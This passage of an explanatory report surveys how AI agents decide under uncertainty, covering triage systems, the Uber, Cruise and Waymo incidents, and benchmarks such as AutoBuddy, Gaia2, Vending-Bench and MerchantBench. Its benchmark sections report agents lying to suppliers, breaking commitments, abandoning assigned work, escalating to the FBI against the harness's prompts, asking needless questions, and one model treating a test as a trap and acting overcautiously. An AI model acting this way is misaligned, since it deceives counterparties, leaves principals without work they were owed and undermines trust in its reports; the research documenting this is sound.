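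Finally, the team calculates an alignment score, which measures how closely the system's choices match the medic's, and asks whether the medic trusts the system. Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system.

McVay reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The adjusted systems matched their targets significantly better than an unadjusted system on all four attributes. Participants trusted a system more when its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either an adjusted system or the unadjusted one, they chose the adjusted one 85% of the time. They could not keep the decision for themselves, so the 85% does not measure how often they would give up control.

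A high alignment score also doesn't make a choice right. A system that copies a medic who strongly favours comrades will favour comrades too, and the patients in the other unit weren't asked to rate their trust in it. In the earlier example, A loses eight times as much expected survival by waiting as B does, so someone ranking them by expected survival would treat B first only if they valued A's life at less than an eighth of B's. Differences in values ought to decide the order mainly when the medical difference is small. Copying a person's attributes doesn't guarantee that, as the case of the thief with the worse injuries shows.

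DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) said that the triage programme would start with small military units and move on to mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the second phase instead applies the method to cybersecurity. The published results come from simulated choices, so they don't show how such a system would perform with dozens of real casualties.

### Finding work that nobody assigned: AutoBuddy

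In all of these tests, someone had already presented the patients and asked for a decision. An office agent often has to notice for itself that a decision is needed. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tests this in a simulated company. The researchers placed 120 tasks for 44 employees among six months of the company's emails, chats, meetings, documents and business records. Most of the other material requires no action from the employee, because somebody has already dealt with the request or it belongs to a colleague.

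The agent gets one employee's workspace on one day and isn't told what needs doing. It lists the tasks it thinks the employee needs to do and cites the record that supports each one. It then carries out each correctly identified task in a new session, working from its own notes. The researchers compare the workspace before and after, so an agent gets little credit for claiming to have sent an email that never arrived.

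Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times each in the same harness. Final scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.698. A model's score is roughly the share of tasks it found multiplied by how well it carried them out, so readers can see whether it lost credit by missing tasks or by doing them poorly.

| Model | Tasks missed, out of 120 | False alarms | Score on tasks found | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
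| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7.0 | 74.0 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3 | 12.6 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.3 | 18.4 | 0.625 | 0.523 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.7 | 127.0 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

The weakest models failed mostly by not noticing tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half of them and took on about 71 requests per run that belonged to colleagues. About four fifths of all misses happened on days when the agent found other tasks, so these models were usually reading the right workspace but overlooked or misread one request among several.

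The strongest models found nearly every task and made their mistakes while doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out which computing jobs had failed and why, but reported this in a chat instead of the requested email. GPT-6.1 Sol found more tasks than any other model but came seventh, because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was stuck in 41% of the tasks it attempted. Some questions like these would seem reasonable to a manager. GPT-6 Luna received two requests on the same day with different rules for sending invoices, treated them as a conflict and asked which rule applied. Chen and colleagues scored this as zero because each request was a separate job. The needless question delays the invoices, but a delay is much easier to put right than sending the wrong invoices.

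Chen and colleagues did not score how well agents ranked tasks. The agent gives each task an urgency and an impact score and can sort its list by them, but in the test it carries out every task it has correctly found. An agent that updated a routine document before dealing with an angry customer would lose no points. False alarms did not reduce the final score either, so Grok 4.7 could come fourth despite reopening 68 finished pieces of work per run. In a real office, people would receive the same report twice and the agent would have less time for work that mattered.

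Each task also has a written request somewhere in the workspace, so AutoBuddy is good evidence that leading models can find a forgotten message. It does not test whether they would notice a danger nobody wrote down, such as a series of small complaints that together point to a faulty product.

### Letting an agent set the order

Letting an AI system move patients up the queue but never down can still delay care, because each patient moved up makes the patients they overtake wait longer. A hospital might choose this rule because under-triage is the worse error, but it would be safer for the system to flag patients for a nurse to see next, and for a nurse to recheck anyone whom several flagged patients had overtaken. The hospital would also need to monitor the number of flags, since a nurse who gets one for every third patient will soon stop treating them as urgent.

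Before that, the hospital could test the system on records from past days, including everyone in the waiting room and the number of doctors on duty, and compare its ranking with what happened to the patients. It should repeat the test after adding a label such as "frequent visitor" to some records. If the ranking depends on values, such as whether blame for an accident should count, the hospital or military command should set the policy in advance and take responsibility for it. Otherwise a patient's place in the queue would depend on which medic's attributes the developers had copied.

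An office can give an agent more freedom, because most routine work can wait a day and most mistakes are easy to correct. The AutoBuddy results support letting a leading model search an inbox and list the tasks, linking each to the message behind it, but not letting it decide alone which tasks to leave undone. A company could test whether an agent can make that decision by giving it twenty real tasks and time for only five, with one urgent request buried in an old thread, and then checking which fifteen it left.

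## Acting in time: driverless cars in unexpected events

A driverless car keeps moving while its software works out what to do, whereas an agent sorting an office inbox loses little by thinking for a few more minutes. More thought usually improves a choice, but it also leaves less time to act on it. An agent in a new situation therefore has to judge how long it can deliberate, often before it knows what it is facing.

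### When to stop thinking

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision in its own right. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), they proposed that an agent should regard each further piece of computation as an action with a benefit and a price. It is worth doing when

expected improvement in the decision > cost of the delay

The agent should keep computing as long as some computation meets this criterion, then act on the best answer it has. Like a medical test, a computation is worthless if it could not change the choice. Calculating these benefits exactly would itself take too long, so Russell and Wefald estimated them roughly, for example by looking only one step of computation ahead.

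An agent can stop thinking at any moment only if it already has an answer to act on. Many algorithms return nothing until they finish. An anytime algorithm, a term that Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in the 1980s, finds a usable answer quickly and then improves it. An anytime route planner might first find any safe path and then look for shorter ones. If it is interrupted during that search, the car may drive a few minutes longer than necessary, but it still has a safe route.

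### What a second costs at 40 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

17.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 23 metres

If the software delays braking by one second, the car travels another 18 metres and needs about 41 metres to stop. If a person is standing 23 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately stops just short of them. With a half-second delay it hits them at about 25 mph, and with a one-second delay at about 35 mph.

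How long the car can safely wait before braking depends on its distance from the person. If the person is 60 metres ahead, the car can watch for two seconds and still stop in time, but waiting any longer risks a collision. A fixed allowance of thinking time would therefore be too short in some situations and too long in others.

The car can also brake gently while it is still identifying the object. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during that second, its total stopping distance is about 35 metres instead of 41. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the braking will have barely inconvenienced the passengers.

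### Uber in Tempe: a second held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the system's records to reconstruct how it had interpreted the woman.

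| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
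| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system first detected her more than 100 metres away, almost four times the distance the car needed to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. But each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. The extra time to observe her was therefore of little use, much as GPT-5.6 Sol gained little from earlier moves when its harness discarded its reasoning.

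At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that it no longer could and detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the employee could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the employee when the delay began.

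When it ended, the system followed a rule. If braking within its limits could still prevent the crash, it would brake up to those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, leaving the employee to take over. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also called such distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and criticised Uber for rarely checking whether its operators were watching the road. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

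The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay increased the impact speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little.

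Pausing to rule out a false alarm can be sensible, but this pause began when the system had the least time to spare. The system could have checked its interpretation several seconds earlier while slowing gently. Wray and colleagues' objection to robots with a preset thinking limit also applies, because the pause lasted one second however urgent the situation was.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation suggests that a simple system designed only for emergency braking could have done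 better than Uber's more complex one.

Uber later removed the delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, and let braking build up four times as fast. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also kept Volvo's system switched on and put a second employee back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

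Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. This result is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph on a busy road, where Uber had expected false alarms to be dangerous.

### Cruise in San Francisco: moving too soon

The Uber car waited too long to brake. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, harmed a pedestrian by moving again too soon after a crash. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath.

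Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for Cruise (2024) and an accompanying engineering analysis. These are the main events, timed from the Cruise car's contact with the woman:

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
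| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

According to the engineering analysis, the car would have missed the woman completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Earlier, while she was crossing in front of it, the car had more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Its predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility.

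The second movement began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. By then the system had lost track of the woman and had wrongly concluded that something had hit the car's side. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It stopped dragging her only because its wheels were slipping, which it interpreted as a fault in its own motion. It never recognised that someone was trapped.

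In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that its cars would often pull out of traffic after a collision and would otherwise stay where they were, depending on the type of impact and its apparent severity. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock to the side, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

Engineers call the resulting stable stop a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because such a stop reduces the risk of a crash but does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. The car mistook the event for a side impact, so it chose a manoeuvre that suited a side impact but was dangerous in the actual situation.

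A fallback should therefore be tolerable even if the agent has misunderstood the situation. Suppose that blocking a lane for a minute counts as a loss of 1 and dragging a person as a loss of 10,000. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.01%. A car that has just hit what may be a person and then lost track of it cannot put the chance that low.

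The car was already stationary at this point, so taking longer to decide would have done little harm. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision they detect. He suggests that Cruise may have been reluctant to let its cars wait because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Pressure to fix one type of failure, such as stopping for too long, can make the opposite failure more likely.

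The people involved were slow too. A remote assistant saw the woman land on the car's bonnet, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team had classified it as a minor collision. The team upgraded it after about two hours, and an engineer told colleagues only at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The engineer worked this out from data that the remote assistance centre had received within seconds of the crash.

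Koopman had to rely on reports that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they present the company favourably. The reports are still detailed enough to show that a person can be connected to the car without being able to stop it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet. It then recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the updated software would have kept the car stationary after this collision. Koopman proposes the broader rule that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

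### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The third event, which involved a whole fleet, began with a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cut affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

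The San Francisco power outage began at around 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and about 21,000 customers still had no power on Sunday morning. According to Waymo's own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule to treat each intersection as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation that a choice was safe, and so many did this at once that requests piled up. Some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion.

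Waymo had introduced these confirmations when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time it suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for the police and fire services.

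Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the size of the support staff and the longest wait. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how close the system normally ran to its limit, or whether the update would prevent the same backlog in a larger fleet.

### Why "stop and ask" can fail for a fleet

When a single car on a quiet street is unsure what to do, stopping to ask for help is usually safe, but this can fail when many cars do it. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 people to help them, and each request takes 30 seconds. The staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the staff receive ten requests a minute and the cars rarely wait.

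During a power cut, each moving car encounters dark signals and requests help once every ten minutes. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, the fleet would make 100 requests a minute, which is more than can be answered, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue stand still and make no new requests. The queue stops growing when 600 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving make 40 requests a minute, the most that can be answered. Each car in the queue then waits about 15 minutes for an answer.

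Each car in this example follows a rule that would be reasonable if it were the only car. The company has four times as many staff as it needs on a normal day, but one event makes all the cars uncertain at once. A staffing plan that assumes cars will need help at different times fails when they all need it for the same reason.

Real situations can be worse than the example because stationary cars create problems for those still moving. A Stanford CIS commentary noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free certain cars first. That is hard if the software and staff treat every car as a separate case. The emergency can also cut the cars' connection to staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks failed along with the traffic lights, and warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood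 or fire.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars ask fewer questions. In the example, if each car asked only once every 25 minutes, the staff could answer every request and the whole fleet could keep moving. However, some questions are worth asking. Police officers were directing traffic at some intersections that Saturday, and a car that applied the four-way-stop rule there without asking could drive against an officer's signal. Waymo should remove the confirmations that staff nearly always approve and keep those where staff often change the decision.

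### What a safety record per mile can show

Waymo defended its service by citing more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. The usual way to test such a safety claim is to compare the company's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The comparison is fair only if both groups drive on similar roads and the crashes are equally serious. It must also account for differences in reporting, since a driverless-car company may record every scrape while many human drivers don't report theirs.

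A rate based on many millions of miles is much better evidence than a handful of dramatic incidents, but it provides little information about rare events. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million miles before this crash, its first to injure a pedestrian. The chance of seeing no such crash in five million miles is 61% if the rate is one per 10 million miles and 95% if it is one per 100 million. At the lower rate, there is still a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 million miles.

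A good safety record can also delay the response to a new kind of failure. Koopman criticises Cruise for keeping its fleet on the road after the crash. Its chief executive justified the decision by calling the event extremely rare and citing the company's overall safety record, but that record could not show whether the next collision would set off the same manoeuvre.

Other reports had also raised concerns about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the cars were cautious enough after receiving two reports of crashes, and it found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Four reports are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they can point to a weakness that investigators should examine.

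Crash rates also leave out the problem seen in the power cut, since a stationary taxi does not raise them even if it is delaying an ambulance. A per-mile comparison can support a claim that a car crashes less often than a human driver in ordinary traffic, but the company also needs to report how long its cars block roads when many of them run into trouble at the same time.

### Language-model agents against the clock

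An agent that books taxis usually has minutes to act rather than a driverless car's seconds, but it can still act too late. *Gaia2* tests whether agents act in time in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, calendar and taxi booking. Unlike in the ARC-AGI-3 games, time keeps passing while the model thinks, so a message may arrive or a deadline may pass before it chooses an action. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the software behind the test, describes how agents must start some actions at a set time and others in response to an event.

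In one task, the agent messages the colleagues its user is due to meet that day and asks who will order the taxi. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent must order it. An automatic checker compares every action that changes something against a correct sequence of actions, and accepts a timed action only if it falls within a set window. The agent can run any number of searches without penalty, but each one takes time.

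GPT-5's results show the trade-off most clearly. The researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort and measured the share of tasks it completed:

| Reasoning effort | Carrying out instructions | Handling unclear requests | Acting on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 39.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 51.9% | 0.0% |

Extra reasoning more than doubled the first two scores but reduced the third to zero. The researchers then repeated the timed tasks with the simulated clock paused while the model was thinking. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore solve about a third of the timed tasks, but not in the time allowed.

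The model still failed about two thirds of the tasks when thinking took no time, so speed was not its only problem. The harness also caused some difficulty because it allowed only one tool call at a time, and some tasks required several actions within a short period.

Extended reasoning does not always make an agent slower overall. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on the timed tasks with extended reasoning and 8.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. With extended reasoning, it wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. A company choosing a model for urgent work should therefore time the whole job rather than judge speed by the length of a single response.

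The harness also showed the model new notifications only between steps. If a colleague answered while the model was thinking, the model could not use the answer until it had finished. An anytime algorithm, by contrast, has a usable answer ready whenever it is interrupted. A harness could reduce the problem by letting urgent messages interrupt the model, or by having the agent set a timer for the taxi before it starts anything else.

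*Gaia2* recommends adaptive compute, which means reasoning briefly about routine steps and longer about difficult ones. This is Russell and Wefald's principle applied to language models. Adaptive compute depends on the agent quickly recognising which steps are difficult, and in a novel situation the agent may misread a difficult step as routine. The Cruise car applied a routine response within a twentieth of a second to a situation that needed much more thought.

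These scores are old and a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. When Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was last archived, in June 2026, its newest entry was from September 2025, and no model on it scored above 8.5% on the timed tasks. Faster models may have reduced the delay considerably, but any agent that reasons for longer to gain accuracy will still act later than it otherwise could.

### Supervising an agent that acts in seconds

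A person can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it and act. In Tempe, the employee looked up about one second before the impact, and a car at 40 mph covers 18 metres in that time. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman. A company that lists a human supervisor as a safeguard should be able to show that the supervisor responds quickly enough in unannounced staged emergencies.

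When harm is only a second or two away, the agent has to act alone, so people have to control it beforehand by setting its limits and testing how it reacts. How much authority it should have can change within a single event. Waiting for permission to brake before a collision could kill somebody, but once the car has stopped, waiting usually does little harm, while moving may do irreversible harm. A driverless car could therefore have full authority to brake but need a person's approval to move after hitting something it cannot identify.

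Approval of this kind works for a fleet only if enough people are available when many cars need them at once. Before a company adds cars, it could simulate a citywide power cut in which every car requests help and part of the mobile network fails, then measure how long the last car waits. If the wait is too long, the company needs more staff, fewer unnecessary requests, or a way for cars to park out of the way without a connection. A regulator could ask for the result along with the crash rate.

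Office agents need a similar arrangement for deadlines. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier by five o'clock, notices that the bank details have changed, and cannot reach the manager. If it keeps investigating, it will miss the deadline, but if it pays, the money may go to a fraudster. The manager can tell the agent in advance to hold any payment to a changed account and accept the late fee, because the company can recover from a late fee much more easily than from a stolen payment.

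## Reasoning consistently over months: AI systems that run shops

When an agent holds a suspicious payment, a manager can review that decision the next morning, but an agent that runs a shop makes thousands of decisions over many months, most of them as simple as reordering crisps or changing a price. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines, points out that a seller's decisions have long-lasting effects on stock and cash. Running a shop, simulated or real, is therefore a good test of whether an agent can keep its facts, commitments and goals consistent.

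### Why many easy decisions make a hard job

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and a job takes 3,000 steps. That is a realistic length, since the longest run in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of running online stores, took 3,599 turns. If errors are independent, the chance of a run without any is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The average run contains three errors. Now suppose the agent notices and repairs 95% of its errors before they do any harm. The chance that no error is left unrepaired is

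(1 − 0.001 × 0.05)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Over a long job, an agent's ability to recover from errors matters more than perfection. To do as well without repairing any errors, the agent would have to make only a twentieth as many, getting 99.995% of its steps right.

The problem is harder than this arithmetic suggests because errors in a shop are not independent. If an agent records 40 cans in stock when there are only 4, it will not reorder. When sales fall, it may conclude that customers have lost interest and cut the price. Both decisions are reasonable given the stock record, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt that record.

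Early facts also drop out of the context window. Suppose each time the harness summarises older text, the summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular instruction. After 50 summaries, the instruction has only a 36% chance of still being there.

An agent's goal can also drift. An agent told to make money may spend more and more of its time answering supplier alerts, until it stops looking for new products. The business can then shrink even if the agent handles every alert correctly.

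### Vending-Bench and the misread delivery

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, tested how well early agents could run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It had to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and send a second agent to stock the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but it could store other information in a notepad and two databases.

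The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844, but got through only 67 simulated days, fewer than Sonnet usually did, so the totals are not strictly comparable. The variation between Sonnet's runs is more informative, because the same model with the same instructions could run the business well or sell nothing.

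Most breakdowns began after a supplier emailed an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and sent the second agent to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours or checking the stock again would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a more dramatic explanation.

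In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and closed it. When the $2 daily fee kept appearing, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The harness repeatedly prompted it to continue, and it replied that no business existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It eventually demanded more than $30,000 within one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but it later reread an old email, noticed from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and started selling again.

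Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their context windows had filled up. Sonnet's window was full after 51 days on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, though with so few models the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. The transcripts are better evidence against this explanation, because they show agents misreading a recent email that was still in the context window. A larger window could not have fixed that, and GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000.

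### Vending-Bench 2: a year with difficult suppliers

These models are long out of date, and Andon Labs has replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent again starts with $500 but has to run the vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its score is its final bank balance. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents get better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version.

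| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, finishing with $35, while Grok 4.7 made more than $10,000. Andon Labs found that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and bought stock cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. So the leading models now tend to keep reasoning consistently beyond the first few months.

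The models still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, almost four times Gemini's balance. The estimate suggests how much the models could still improve, but it does not show that an ordinary person would beat them, because Andon Labs designed the simulation and knows its rules.

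Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs said this caution explained only part of the poor result. The score may therefore understate how well the model would run a real shop. But the score could also reflect a real weakness, since a shopkeeper who suspects a genuine complaint is a trick may handle it badly.

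An agent can reach a high balance without keeping its commitments. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw and kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its old distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were the distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so these were not lapses of memory. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, so agents did not have to lie to do well.

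### MerchantBench: agents that slowly stop working

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running an online store for 365 simulated days, using records of 98,843 products from a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent starts with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit, and can list up to 50 products. It can act twice a day. When a customer orders something, the store pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, so the agent has to connect them to its earlier choices.

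The researchers ran eight models in two harnesses, three times each. One harness, ReAct, is a simple loop with the store's tools and a memory document. The other, Hermes, adds planning, code, longer-term memory and reusable written procedures. For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience also ran the store, as did a simple program. Every day, the program removed products that had not sold for a week or had supply problems, and replaced them with products from the daily market report.

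| Operator | Final assets in yuan | Share of the human average | Activity in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 27.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 24.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 18.8% | 99.4% |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 9.5% | 11.1% |

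The last column shows how often each operator acted when given the chance during its least active 30 days. The people never missed a turn, but many agents gradually stopped working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Six of the 16 combinations of model and harness ended with less than the simple program.

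The program never missed a turn either, but it made only a ninth as much as the people, so activity alone was not enough. The people also changed their approach as they saw new evidence. When a popular product kept causing refunds, they removed it and searched for a similar one that would attract the same customers. They bought more expensive goods as they earned more, while several models kept buying in the same price range all year.

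Qwen3.7-Max had the best average, but the standard deviation of its three results was 55% of that average. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct had a standard deviation of 3.3% of its average. An owner with one shop might reasonably prefer Sol's smaller but steadier return.

Three people are a small sample, and Shi and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 or earlier. Newer models would probably do better on this test, since GPT-6 Sol made 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2. The result is stronger evidence about how agents fail than about the current gap between agents and people.

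### Real shops, from Project Vend to Mona

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. They called the agent Claudius and the experiment Project Vend. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and message customers on the office's chat system.

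Claudius lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that for a time it had claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench respond to prices, but the employees also argued, joked and asked for discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents running its other machines handled small tasks well but, like Claudius, often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered customers credit at its happy-hour price, which was in effect a loan on terrible terms for the shop.

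For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and gave Claudius software for keeping customer records. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The Decoder reports that Seymour Cash set business goals and approved strategies. The project added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

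That is a real improvement, but nobody can say which change produced it, because Anthropic kept altering the system throughout. The most doubtful change is the addition of a chief executive agent. The Decoder's headline describes the shop as making money "while debating eternal transcendence", which suggests that a second agent does not by itself keep the first on task.

Andon Labs has since given physical retail businesses to agents called Luna and Mona. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Mona brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, but lost money on one event it took on for exposure. The 44,000 kronor is sales, not profit, so it does not show whether Mona could keep a business going without help.

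### What METR's time horizons measure

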